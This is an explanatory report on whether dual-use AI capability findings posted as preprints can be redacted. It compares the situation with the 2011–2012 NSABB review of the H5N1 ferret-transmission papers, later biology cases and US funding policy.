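# Dual-use AI findings posted as preprints, and whether the H5N1 redaction precedent can reach arXiv

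## What is a dual-use AI finding, and who can hold one back?

Dual-use research can serve legitimate purposes but can also be used to cause serious harm. For the life sciences, US policy long had a narrower category, dual-use research of concern (DURC). The 2012 definition covers work reasonably expected to yield knowledge or products that someone could directly misapply to pose a significant threat, according to *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework*, a page from the US health department's preparedness office (ASPR). A single AI model can have both beneficial and harmful uses. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* gives the example of a model that designs antibodies to bind an influenza surface protein. Someone could use the same model to make a viral protein bind more tightly to the cells it infects.

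AI has no settled equivalent of the term "dual-use research of concern" (DURC). *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar phrase, "dual-use capabilities of concern", but limits it to biology. The broader term "capability finding" covers any result showing that an AI system can do something that could help an attacker. It also covers any result found by an AI system that could itself help an attacker.

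Researchers often make such findings public as preprints, papers released before peer review or without it, usually on a preprint server such as arXiv or bioRxiv. Whether anyone can hold a finding back depends on whether the paper has a gatekeeper, a person or body that must consent before it becomes public. A gatekeeper can stop a paper altogether or ask for redaction, in which the authors publish the result but leave out the details needed to repeat it. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the US government, recommended redacting two papers on H5N1 bird flu. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* recounts that the researchers had submitted them to *Science* and *Nature*. When an author posts straight to a preprint server, no journal acts as gatekeeper.

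### Four kinds of finding

How much a redaction can protect depends on what the paper contains. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, list what an AI researcher can choose to publish: basic insights, detailed results, code, datasets, trained networks and easy-to-use tools. Leaving out the code and tools makes the work harder for less skilled attackers and defenders to apply. They argue that publication most helps people who can use the knowledge but could not discover it themselves.

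Some papers only measure what a model does. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) examines how easily public posts can influence which sources AI search tools cite, including the effect of where people post and how much. The team published the figures but withheld the templates for generating content and other tools that would make manipulation easier. They argued for publishing on the grounds that companies already sell this kind of manipulation, that defenders need the numbers more than manipulators do, and that nobody could assess how serious the problem is without them. A measurement paper can leave out its prompts, test items and records of the model's output, but the score is harder to leave out because it is the finding. A reader who sees only the score still learns that the task is feasible and roughly how often it works, which may be much of what an attacker wanted to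 know if the model is open to the public.

Researchers can withhold more when the finding is a method or tool. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) reviewed 54 papers on AI agents built for offensive hacking, of which 27 released source code or prompts and 27 withheld them. The review detected no other concrete countermeasure in the papers that withheld them. Those papers were also less likely to acknowledge that the work was dual-use (44%, against 70% of the papers that released), so a missing code link is poor evidence that anyone weighed the risk. Readers of a paper without code still learn that the approach works and, usually, the outline of its design. Shevlane and Dafoe caution that such a publication often prompts further work that lowers the barrier to use.

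A weakness that a model discovers is different because the secret may be a single idea. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that was a candidate for a US standard but not yet in use. Anthropic's model found a symmetry in the scheme's underlying mathematical structure that cut the expected work needed to break the smallest key size from 2<sup>64</sup> to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of about 67 million. Anthropic published the full method with demonstration code. If it had removed both, readers would still have learned which scheme was weak, that the search took about 60 hours and $100,000, and that the person supervising it was not an expert in that branch of cryptography. Earlier work had proved that a symmetry of this type would permit an attack but had not settled whether one could feasibly be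 found. A specialist who heard only that HAWK had weakened would therefore probably have known where to look.

The same release contains a second result that shows how useful a claim can be even without the method behind it. Anthropic's researchers wanted a better attack on a shortened version of AES, a very widely used cipher. The first runs failed because the model kept concluding that no improvement was possible, and the researchers made progress only after one of them told it to stop assuming this. Anyone who knows that an improvement exists starts without that obstacle. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed much less in December, when they announced weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet but did not name an algorithm. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they will not publish their methods.

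Released model weights leave the least room for redaction. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run the model and alter it. Commey (2026) notes in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that a developer cannot recall released copies and that a skilled user can strip the default safeguards, though the defaults may still deter casual misuse. A developer can instead publish the paper and keep the weights, perhaps offering the model through a hosted service. Readers then learn that such a model is possible and, if the paper describes the training, how to build one. OpenAI tried this in February 2019 with the larger versions of its language model GPT-2. Two master's students at Brown University replicated the model and published their version. Shevlane and Dafoe report that they did so to show that partial publication was futile.

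That example is weaker evidence than the students hoped, because a delay can be useful even if it ends. Commey argues that withholding delays only people who have no other route to a comparable capability. If well-funded attackers find substitutes sooner than ordinary defenders do, the defenders wait longer. The delay may be short. A November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones.

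There are options between full publication and silence for any of these findings. The disclosure ladder in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) includes redaction, managed access, in which vetted researchers receive the weights, prompts or test records, and delayed release, in which the authors announce that the finding exists and release it once the risk has fallen. Someone still has to decide which option suits a given paper.

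### One paper, two routes

Suppose a US university group with a federal grant uses an AI model to predict changes to a virus, tests some of them in the laboratory and writes a paper for a journal.

The funder is the first party that can hold back a finding, well before there is a paper. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which replaced the DURC policies in July, requires agencies to refuse money for work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in specified ways. If work might have that result, an independent body reviews the proposal, and the agency can attach conditions, including limits on how the group shares information. A group that breaks the rules can lose its funding and its eligibility for up to five years.

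The next party, the university, must set up a review entity of at least five experts, who assess the risks with the lead researcher and check any approved plan every year. Some institutions also review what they release. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme for a biosecurity centre at RAND, a US research organisation, to score projects by the probability and impact of misuse. A high score can mean that the work goes ahead but the methods or data stay out of the publication.

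The manuscript then goes to an editor. Under its policy on *Dual Use Research of Concern*, Springer reserves the right to seek expert advice, commission a peer review of the misuse risk alone, and decline the paper. Reviewers can flag a risk, and some journals ask them to, but the editor decides whether to publish.

Four parties could therefore stop or change this paper, but the last two seldom do. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* (Musunuri, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2021) found that only a minority of life-science journals had written policies for assessing dual-use risk. The 2026 policy suggests that editors "could consider" stricter review but adds no duty. Springer expects the risks to outweigh the benefits "only very rarely". *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* reports that editors almost always published papers of this kind in full.

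If the group instead posts the manuscript to a preprint server on the day they finish it, the funder and the university keep whatever power the grant and the employment contract gave them, but neither handles the upload. They can prevent it only if they set terms in advance and the researchers respect them; otherwise they can punish it afterwards. The editor and reviewers are not involved, or become involved only later, when any methods they ask to cut are already public. Instead, the server moderates the manuscript, checking its topic, form and basic scholarly standard, but does not peer-review it. Smith and Sandbrink (2022), in *Biosecurity in an age of open science*, found that bioRxiv and its medical sister site medRxiv screened for biosecurity or dual-use risks, whereas arXiv's public explanation of its moderation mentioned neither safety nor security. They also observed that authors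 have little reason to prefer one server to another, so a strict server is easy to avoid. WHO's *Governance of dual-use research*, the report of a September 2025 meeting with editors and a preprint publisher, lists "alternative publication routes" among the vulnerabilities.

Most AI papers do not face even the early checks. The 2026 policy does not prohibit purely computational research, including software that designs new biological agents, unless it involves a country, institution or person on a government list of concern. A study of what a model can do on a computer would ordinarily fall outside the policy, even with a federal grant. When an AI company pays its own staff to do the research, it is both funder and institution, and it may have commercial reasons to publish or withhold the findings. Anthropic sent its attack on HAWK to the scheme's designers in June and shared advance copies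 of its findings with government and industry partners. It describes consulting these recipients and does not suggest that any of them could veto publication. If a researcher has no grant and no employer, only the preprint server's moderators can hold the paper back.

### Why posting is hard to undo

An author can delete or delay a paper until arXiv announces it. After that, according to the site's help page *Withdrawing an article*, a withdrawal only adds a new version, marked as withdrawn and without a link to the text, while earlier versions stay available in full. A replacement also leaves earlier versions available. *Submission Version Availability*, another arXiv page, describes every public version as a permanent part of the scientific record. If an author posts a redacted second version, readers can therefore still open the original and compare the two to see which lines the author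 thought dangerous.

bioRxiv has a similar rule. bioRxiv's *Preprint withdrawals* (2023) allows removal only in extraordinary circumstances, so there is at least an exception to invoke.

Removing a paper from arXiv would not remove copies held elsewhere. According to its *Bulk Access Overview*, arXiv offers its papers in bulk through Amazon's cloud service and the data site Kaggle, and lets programs crawl a copy of the site. Rao, Young and colleagues (2024) also assembled a dataset of more than 14,000 withdrawn papers, with the reasons their authors gave, for research on retractions. A redaction therefore has to happen before the paper is announced.

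### What a redaction needs

Researchers are free to post their own capability findings. Removing the dangerous details before a finding becomes public would require someone who sees the paper in time, can judge it, and can enforce a decision.

The journal system let outsiders see a paper before it was published, because authors had to submit the manuscript and wait. On a preprint server, the wait lasts only from upload to announcement, and the server's moderators are the only outsiders who look at the paper during that time. Anyone else must rely on the authors to share it early.

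Judging a finding is hard. Two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that the model's AES attack was correct, and a reviewer must judge more than correctness. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether attackers would have found the result anyway, whether they could apply it, and whether defenders have a remedy they can spread. Software flaws can often be patched quickly, but when a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key in 2003, the only complete remedy was to replace the lock system. The same degree of openness that can help defenders fix software can leave them exposed when a flaw is harder to fix.

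Posting a finding as a preprint weakens the power to hold it back more than it weakens the other conditions. The NSABB could only advise, an editor can refuse a paper for only one journal, and a funder can threaten the next grant. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* explains that a 1985 presidential directive left US fundamental research either open or classified, so redaction had no obvious legal basis unless export controls applied. Preprint servers can also refuse a paper, but they can't keep it off other servers. Smith and Sandbrink knew of at least one paper that bioRxiv's moderators had seen in time, judged, and turned away over public-health concerns, but that later appeared on arXiv.

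## What happened to the H5N1 papers in 2011 and 2012?

In late 2011 the NSABB advised that two papers on H5N1 bird flu be published without their methods. Four months later it changed its advice, and both papers came out in full. A few people read redacted versions, but no journal published one. The precedent is a failed request to redact, and most of the reasons it failed are on the public record. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints the main official statements.

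### The experiments and the referral

H5N1 has circulated in poultry since the 1990s and occasionally infects people, nearly always after contact with infected birds. By April 2012 WHO had counted about 600 confirmed human cases since 2003, nearly 60% of them fatal. The virus rarely passed between people, and scientists did not know whether it could evolve to do so easily.

In 2006 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US medical research agency, convened a panel that made this question a priority. NIH then funded several projects, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, a feature first published in *Nature*. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam led one, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin-Madison and the University of Tokyo led another.

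Both teams used ferrets, the best available but imperfect animal model for human flu. Each produced an altered virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. Fouchier's team altered the wild H5N1 virus, while Kawaoka's built a hybrid from H5N1 and a milder flu virus. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

The NIH institute that funded both studies referred the papers to the NSABB. Anthony Fauci, then its director, described the referral in his 2012 Senate testimony, *Dual Use Research of Concern*. Institute staff who knew the results recognised that they might be DURC and passed the manuscripts to the NIH office that manages the board. Board members later gave some of the credit to the journals and their peer reviewers, who had also seen the problem. The United States did not yet require its agencies to screen the research they funded for this kind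 of risk, so the referral depended on somebody noticing the risk.

### The first review

Couriers began delivering the manuscripts to eight board members on 12 October 2011, with instructions to destroy the copies after the review. The other voting members, 22 in all, soon joined in, along with about two dozen non-voting members and advisers. They spent five and a half weeks on the papers, exchanging hundreds of emails and holding more than 24 hours of conference calls.

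On 21 November, the board recommended that the papers give their general conclusions but omit the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. It also wanted the authors to explain the public health benefits of the work and the safety measures they had taken. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, agreed and sent the advice to the authors and editors. NIH called the recommendations "non-binding" in its public announcement of 20 December.

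The board had never before asked for a restriction of this kind. In 2005 it had reviewed work that reconstructed the 1918 pandemic flu virus and recommended full publication. Its members explained the change in an article in *Science* in January 2012. They judged the possible harm unusually large, because a virus that spread between people and stayed as deadly as H5N1 could cause a catastrophic pandemic. Detailed methods could help a person, an organisation or a government make such a virus. Publishing the result without the methods would still warn health authorities that H5N1 could adapt to mammals, which nobody had known for certain.

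Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist on the board, disliked redaction at first because he thought it a slippery slope. He changed his mind when the evidence persuaded him that others could repeat the experiments fairly easily. Scientific American quotes him as saying that the board did not want to "put a recipe out there". The board also feared that a full account would draw more laboratories into the work, making an accidental release more likely.

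The board was less united than the announcement suggested. Paul Keim, a microbiologist and the board's acting chair, told the Senate that members had unanimously opposed full publication but had split over whether to recommend redaction instead (*Testimony of Dr. Paul S. Keim*, 2012). He did not say what the minority had wanted.

Supporters of redaction assumed that publishing the conclusions without the details would preserve most of the benefit and remove most of the danger. Many flu researchers disagreed. Laboratories that monitor wild flu viruses wanted to know which genetic changes to look for, and the board was asking the authors to remove that information. A spokesman for Kawaoka's university argued that the same process was already happening in nature, so the people watching for dangerous strains needed the results.

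Other critics said the details would leak whatever the journals did. Keim agreed that they would get out eventually. In CIDRAP News' *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* (2011), he defended redaction as a way to delay their release, so that vaccine and drug work could get a head start and a wider discussion could begin. He called it a request to postpone and denied that it was censorship. On this view, redaction could succeed even if the details leaked after a year or two, provided that somebody had used the time.

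Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, said his response to the advice would depend heavily on a written, transparent government plan to give the missing information to every responsible scientist who asked for it. Philip Campbell, the editor of *Nature*, also said that researchers must have the full details, and began discussing how they could get them. Fouchier's team disagreed with the advice but "grudgingly" sent *Science* a revised version. The government promised to set up secure access for people with a legitimate need. It called this "controlled access" in its documents, and it amounts to managed access.

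### The moratorium and the Geneva meeting

On 20 January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and other leading flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause on experiments that made H5N1 more transmissible in mammals and on those that used the new ferret strains. The board had instead discussed a pause in communicating such results. NIH and other US agencies agreed to observe the moratorium, which the researchers later extended. Both journals held the papers back in the meantime.

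WHO brought 22 people together in Geneva on 16 and 17 February. Most were flu researchers. Both authors attended, as did Keim and representatives of the US institute that had funded the research. The group read the full and redacted versions of both papers under tight security. WHO had asked them for practical answers about these two papers and the altered viruses, and left the wider argument over such research for later meetings.

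The group preferred full publication. Its report concluded that redaction was "not viable" for the two papers because public health laboratories urgently needed the information. Some participants argued that knowledgeable scientists could easily work out the removed details, since the methods were standard. They also saw no workable way to send the details to laboratories in many countries and still keep them confidential.

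The point about standard methods is strong for flu specialists, but it does not settle whether redaction would have slowed a less expert person, who might be able to follow published methods but not work them out alone. Secrecy was already limited, however. In *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*, Butler quotes the biodefence expert Richard Ebright as saying that many flu researchers had already seen the papers.

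The meeting had no power to decide anything either. David Fidler, an international law specialist, pointed out that Keim and the US government still opposed full publication. The participants themselves wanted the journals to wait until after a safety review and a campaign to explain the research to the public. According to Waters in *Bird Flu Research Reconsidered*, Fauci announced on 29 February that the government would ask the NSABB to reconsider.

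### The second review

The board met in private at NIH on 29 and 30 March, with about 60 officials and non-voting members observing. Members read the revised manuscripts silently for two hours and then questioned the authors, including Fouchier for more than two hours. They also heard unpublished data on how the virus was evolving in the wild and a classified briefing from US intelligence officials. On the first day of the meeting, the government released a policy for reviewing dual-use research of concern earlier in a project, which the board also took into account.

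All the NSABB voting members present recommended publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications. The NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) said that Fouchier should not add anything that would enable someone to build a virus both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between mammals. The majority still believed that some details should not be published, but thought that the revised paper did not contain them.

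The two sides disagreed most sharply about how dangerous Fouchier's virus was. The majority found that the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and airborne, so the paper would not directly enable misuse in the near term. Fouchier had explained that the virus killed ferrets only when researchers put it directly into their airways. Many people had wrongly believed that ferrets died after catching it through the air.

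But wild H5N1 kills ferrets in the same way, so the clarification was no evidence that the altered virus was milder. David Relman, a microbiologist who voted against publication, said he had seen no data suggesting it was. Thomas Inglesby, a physician who directed the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center's Center for Biosecurity and was not on the board, made the same argument to the Senate. The minority concluded that the paper could immediately help someone misuse the research. Keim told senators that the teams had used relatively few ferrets and that some of the data were less than definitive. On this point, the dissenters' reading seems at least as well supported as the majority's.

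Kawaoka's paper was easier to judge because his team had worked with a milder virus. Keim compared this with ordinary laboratory safety practice, in which researchers prefer to use a weakened strain when adding a new property to a dangerous microbe.

The board also disagreed about the benefits of publishing. The majority thought that new field data had strengthened the case for publishing the mutations, and that knowing them could improve surveillance, help officials judge the risk from circulating strains and guide the choice of vaccine stocks. The minority replied that viruses in nature might evolve differently and that focusing too much on the laboratory mutations could distract from more important ones. They also argued that surveillance systems were poorly equipped to catch a highly transmissible virus before it spread.

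Inglesby added that few surveillance programmes collected genetic data quickly, and that an infected flock would be culled whatever mutations the virus carried. Fauci replied at the hearing that basic research builds up gradually, and that NIH would fund very little if every study had to bring an immediate benefit. Inglesby accepted this for most science but wanted a higher bar for the rare experiment that could start a pandemic. He noted that supporters of the H5N1 work had themselves promised urgent practical benefits, and said he had seen no compelling case for them.

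The majority also gave a diplomatic reason. Preparing for a pandemic depends on countries sharing virus samples and information, and WHO members had agreed on a framework for this in 2011 after years of negotiation. If the United States appeared to withhold useful findings from countries where H5N1 was killing people and poultry, those countries might stop cooperating. The minority accepted that cooperation was essential but doubted that the paper would bring much benefit in the near term.

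NIH's director, Francis Collins, announced in April that he and the HHS Secretary agreed with the board and had told the journals so. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in early May. *Science* published Fouchier's in June, after the Dutch authorities dealt with a separate export-control question. The blog Emptywheel noted that *Science* devoted a whole issue to H5N1 and opened it to non-subscribers.

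### The search for managed access

The editors had said they would print redacted papers only if there was a system for managed access, which the government had promised to provide. According to all the documents, it never did, but they give different impressions of how hopeless the search for such a system had become by March.

Scientific American reports that Collins told the board that export controls and other countries' freedom-of-information laws made it impossible to set up selective release quickly. Members took this to mean that redaction was no longer a practical option and that they could recommend only full publication or none. The NSABB's *Attributes of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza H5N1 Research* (2012), published that November, gives a less final account, in which officials told members in March that they had not yet identified a mechanism but were still exploring the possibilities.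 The two accounts are compatible if Collins was speaking only of what could be done in time for these papers. WHO's report similarly ruled out a system in the very short term but allowed that one might be useful later.

The board's March findings and *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins* (Collins, 2012) both base the decision to publish on the value of the research and the low risk of direct misuse. Neither cites the lack of managed access as a reason, but it probably affected the vote. Keim and several others connected with the board said afterwards that they would still have preferred to publish the papers with controlled access to some of the data. At least some members therefore seem to have been choosing between two options they liked less than this.

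Building such a system would have meant deciding who qualified, who would run it, how to send the details securely and who would be liable if they leaked. Applicants would have come from many countries with different laws. Four months was very little time to settle all this. The board had recommended in 2007 that the government develop ways to communicate sensitive research, including restricted publication, but scientists had resisted new procedures and little had been done.

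In March 2012 the whole NSABB, including the six dissenters, called the need for a mechanism critical. By November there was still none. The board described only two options. Researchers could publish openly, or the government could severely restrict the information, for instance by classifying it.

### Seeing, judging and stopping the papers

The NSABB saw the manuscripts before the journals printed them, but several people involved thought this was far too late. Relman said that nobody wanted to discuss such questions at "the eleventh hour and fifty-ninth minute". By then the experiments were finished, and Fouchier had presented his results at a conference in Malta in September. Butler and Ledford report in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* that Ebright believed much of the information was already public and that somebody would probably leak the rest online.

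The funder could have stepped in earlier. A 2004 report from the US National Academies had listed seven types of experiment that deserved close scrutiny, and Keim said the H5N1 projects matched at least two. Robert Webster, a virologist on the 2006 panel that set the research priorities, recalled that the panel paid close attention to laboratory safety but that dual-use concerns "didn't really surface". If the funder had raised these concerns then, it could have changed the experiments or agreed terms for publication before the papers were written.

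The board had more expertise than most reviewers could call on, yet its second judgement drew serious complaints from one of its own members. Michael Osterholm, a public health researcher and one of the six dissenters, wrote to NIH on 12 April that the March meeting had been one-sided and designed to produce a vote for publication. He thought it was meant more to get out of a difficult situation than to weigh risks and benefits. He also wrote that Fouchier had described a further, unpublished result at the meeting that would raise the same problem.

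Keim conceded part of this in the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Biological Security* (2012), the transcript of a hearing held on 26 April, acknowledging that the main speakers had been the two authors and a colleague who worked with both teams, all of whom had an interest in publication. He thought that experienced scientists could allow for such a bias, and that the long questioning of Fouchier showed that they had. NIH also defended the agenda, saying in CIDRAP News' *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* that it had aimed for the most rigorous scientific review. Relman complained that he had too little time to assess new data that had not yet been peer-reviewed.

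The intelligence briefing is harder to defend. It gave many board members the impression that full publication would add little to the risk of misuse and that withholding the papers would probably have bad political consequences. Keim said it had greatly influenced the vote, although the academics on the board could not examine the evidence and largely had to take the conclusions on faith. Fauci disagreed with Osterholm's criticism of the briefing and said he trusted the intelligence agencies to tell the board what it needed to know. The agencies may have been right, but on this question the board was relaying their judgement.

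Some observers also asked whether NIH should manage a board that was reviewing NIH-funded research, especially when some members relied on NIH grants. Michael Imperiale, a virologist on the board, admitted the thought of offending the agency had crossed his mind, but said he had followed his conscience in voting for publication. Fauci called the idea of retaliation "preposterous".

The power to stop the papers was weakest of all. HHS passed on the board's advice only as a request. The request had force only because two editors were willing to wait and a US agency had funded the research and might fund more. The editors' cooperation depended on a managed-access system that the government never delivered. The agency had already spent its money, and one of the laboratories was in another country. The authors cooperated, even though Fouchier's team thought the advice was wrong, so the government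 never tested what it could do if they refused.

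## Has biology held back methods since H5N1?

The H5N1 request did not become a working precedent in biology. In the clearest later case, a journal published two 2013 papers on a botulinum toxin without the toxin's genetic sequence, which was needed to reproduce the finding. The authors asked to leave it out and the editors agreed; no government body ordered or recommended the omission. Other scientists published the sequence 14 months later. Authors may have quietly dropped details from other papers, and those omissions would not appear in a count of announced redactions.

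Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues wrote in *Redaction of Sensitive Data in the Publication of Dual Use Research* (2013) that they knew of no earlier redaction in a life-science journal over security concerns. They also pointed to at least two papers since the H5N1 dispute that described laboratory changes giving bird flu viruses new abilities. Journals published both in full, with editorials explaining why. According to *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*, editors who received such papers usually asked for more detail about laboratory safety and often added an editorial on the work's scientific value.

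| Paper | Who outside the team saw it first | What they or the authors asked for | What came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on the milk supply, 2005 | The journal and HHS | HHS opposed publication | The full paper, about four weeks late |
| 1918 flu virus, 2005 | The journals, health officials and the NSABB | No redaction | Both papers in full |
| Botulinum toxin, 2013 | The journal | The authors asked to omit the sequence | Two papers without the sequence |
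| Horsepox synthesis, 2018 | The journal and its dual-use committee | No redaction | The full paper |
| Boston University coronavirus, 2022 | The preprint server's screeners | Nothing before posting | The full preprint |

### Two cases from 2005

HHS had tried to influence what a journal printed six years before the H5N1 papers. Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu of Stanford University had modelled a botulinum toxin attack on the US milk supply and described the dairy industry's weak points and measures that might protect it. *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* planned to publish the paper on 25 May 2005 but delayed it to consider objections from HHS (Check, 2005, *Bioterror paper gets online*). Senior HHS official Stewart Simonson argued that the details could have very serious consequences for public health and national security.

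The journal published the paper about four weeks later "as originally accepted", McCook reports in *PNAS publishes bioterror paper, after all*. Bruce Alberts, then president of the National Academy of Sciences, defended the decision in an editorial. He was editing *Science* when the H5N1 request arrived. Simonson still disagreed, and a spokesman complained in HealthDay's *Bioterrorists Could Poison Milk Supply With Botulism* that HHS, not the Academy, would have to deal with any dire consequences.

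The papers on the 1918 flu virus appeared that October. *Science* had consulted the heads of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), Fauci's NIH institute and the NIH biotechnology policy office, who all thought the benefits far outweighed the risks. At the last minute, HHS Secretary Michael Leavitt insisted that the NSABB review the work, and the board approved it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research* reports that Donald Kennedy, the editor of *Science*, believed the journal could have published the work regardless of the board's decision, and would have. He based this on the 1985 directive, which left fundamental research either open or classified.

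The government had more control over this research than it later had over the H5N1 projects, because all the laboratory work took place at the CDC, with some funding from the Department of Agriculture and NIH. But the officials best placed to stop the papers wanted them published, so the case never tested that control.

### The botulinum sequence

In October 2013 Stephen Arnon's team at the California Department of Public Health reported what they believed was the first new type of botulinum toxin in more than 40 years. They had found it in a sample from a sick baby, and their tests suggested that the available treatments did not work against it. GBH (2014) reports that editors at the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* agreed to Arnon's request to omit the toxin's sequence, which might have helped someone make a weapon. To allow this, the journal waived its rule that authors must deposit such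 sequences in a public database.

The journal gave the impression that the government had cleared this arrangement. According to CIDRAP's *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details*, the journal's editorial described detailed consultations with several agencies, including CDC and the FBI, and said that the authors had "received approval" to publish without the sequence. HHS publicly denied this. In *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin*, Korch (2014) wrote for the department that officials had spoken to Arnon about the work but had not seen the manuscripts, had no authority to approve or reject them, and had not recommended withholding the sequence. The NSABB was not involved either. The idea of withholding the sequence therefore came from the authors, and the editors decided to publish without it.

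Several people who had disagreed over H5N1 welcomed the journal's redaction. Relman and Osterholm, who had voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, co-wrote a 2013 editorial on it with Imperiale, who had voted for publication. They saw the journal as carrying out what the NSABB had first recommended in 2011. They also noted that the journal had not settled who counted as a responsible scientist, how such scientists would get the data, who would preserve it or when the withholding would end. They did not know whether anyone had formally checked the arrangement against export-control rules. They expected the secrecy to be temporary, because an antitoxin seemed feasible in the near to medium term.

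Scientists at CDC and the University of Wisconsin found that a licensed antitoxin already worked against the toxin. Susan Maslanka, who led the study, guessed that the California team had used an older military antitoxin that had lost some of its strength. Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), who knew about CDC's early results, published the sequence in December 2014. The CDC study did not appear until June 2015, as CIDRAP reported at the time.

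The authors' worry was reasonable given their evidence, but they had overestimated the danger. Other laboratories could discover this only by studying the bacterium. Federal rules on dangerous agents gave vetted researchers a form of managed access to the strain, but there was no such arrangement for the sequence. Keim, the NSABB's former chair, praised the redaction but thought the strain should have been sent out sooner, perhaps even before publication. He also objected that researchers had to sequence the strain again when the authors could have shared the sequence under a confidentiality agreement. He suggested giving such data to a neutral third party or setting a date for its release.

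The same rules probably helped keep the sequence secret, because nobody could read it without the bacterium, and few laboratories could legally obtain the bacterium. Reproducing a withheld AI method usually doesn't require a rare physical sample.

### Horsepox and the Boston preprint

In January 2018, by contrast, *PLOS ONE* published a University of Alberta team's methods for rebuilding horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus, from synthesised DNA. Critics feared that the work would make it easier to recreate smallpox, but the journal's dual-use committee reviewed the paper and judged that the benefits outweighed the risks. A drug company, Tonix, had supported the research, so no US agency could have set terms for publication through a government grant.

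A Boston University team did not have to persuade an editor before describing its hybrid COVID-19 virus in a preprint on 14 October 2022. The team had combined the spike protein of the Omicron variant with an early strain of the virus to find out why Omicron caused milder disease. Gillum and Vogel (2022) report that the hybrid killed 80% of the infected mice in one experiment. Scientific American's *Which COVID Studies Pose a Biohazard?* reports that the ensuing controversy led researchers to ask funders for clearer guidance.

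The preprint cited NIH grants, but NIH had not known about the hybrid virus. Emily Erbelding, who directed the relevant division of the NIH infectious disease institute, said the original grant application did not specify the work precisely. The university replied that its virus was less dangerous than the original strain and that the study was not gain-of-function research, a loose term for work that gives an organism new or stronger properties. CIDRAP's *Lab-made SARS-CoV-2 study prompts gain-of-function questions* describes both positions.

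Whether NIH could have expected to be told about the study depended on who had paid for it. The team's director said they had no duty to tell the agency, because its money had not supported that part of the work, but acknowledged that the guidelines were unclear. In *US Agency to Look into Project on Modified Coronavirus*, Offord quotes a remark that it was "a murky world". NIH wrote to the university on 20 October. Five days later Gloria Waters (2022), the university's vice president for research, replied that the team should not have cited three of the five NIH grants in the preprint. The other two had paid for equipment. According to Boston University's *BU Responds to NIH Funding Clarification Request after False Stories*, the university had funded the study itself.

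The methods had been public for 11 days by the time of that reply. To have them removed, NIH would have needed to know about the experiment earlier, and a clear grant condition would have helped only if the grant covered the work.

### From papers to grants

After H5N1, the US government tried to catch dangerous research before it began. Its March 2012 policy on dual-use research of concern (DURC) covered federally funded research that involved any of 15 listed pathogens and toxins and could reasonably be expected to have one of seven effects, such as making an agent spread more easily. If the work also met the definition of DURC, the funding agency had to assess its risks and benefits and review a plan to reduce the risks. If the plan was not enough, the agency could refuse funding, classify the research or ask the researchers to redact their papers voluntarily, as the government had asked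 the H5N1 researchers to do.

Epstein (2025) writes in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that this policy would have caught the H5N1 projects if it had existed when researchers first proposed them. A companion policy in 2014 made institutions responsible for overseeing such work. That October, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, the White House also paused funding for experiments expected to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. HHS ended its part of the pause in December 2017, when it introduced a separate review for research that might create a potential pandemic pathogen.

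The rules also changed what funders expected researchers to publish. HHS's 2013 criteria for H5N1 research required that researchers expect to share their results broadly. White House guidance in 2017 instead asked for results to be "responsibly communicated", in line with any terms attached to the funding. Epstein explains that sharing a result widely might sometimes increase the chance of misuse. The new wording gave funders more room to agree limits on a paper before it was written.

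Epstein counts only four proposals that reached the new HHS review in seven years. HHS approved two with changes, funded only the less worrying parts of a third and rejected the fourth. He finds this hard to reconcile with a survey of biosafety professionals, in which 63 of 361 respondents said their institution did research that might create an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. Some respondents may have worked at the same institution, and some may have misunderstood the definition. If they did understand it, most of the relevant research was not being reviewed. Either way, the low number is poor evidence that funders were identifying the kind of research that journals had previously noticed by chance.

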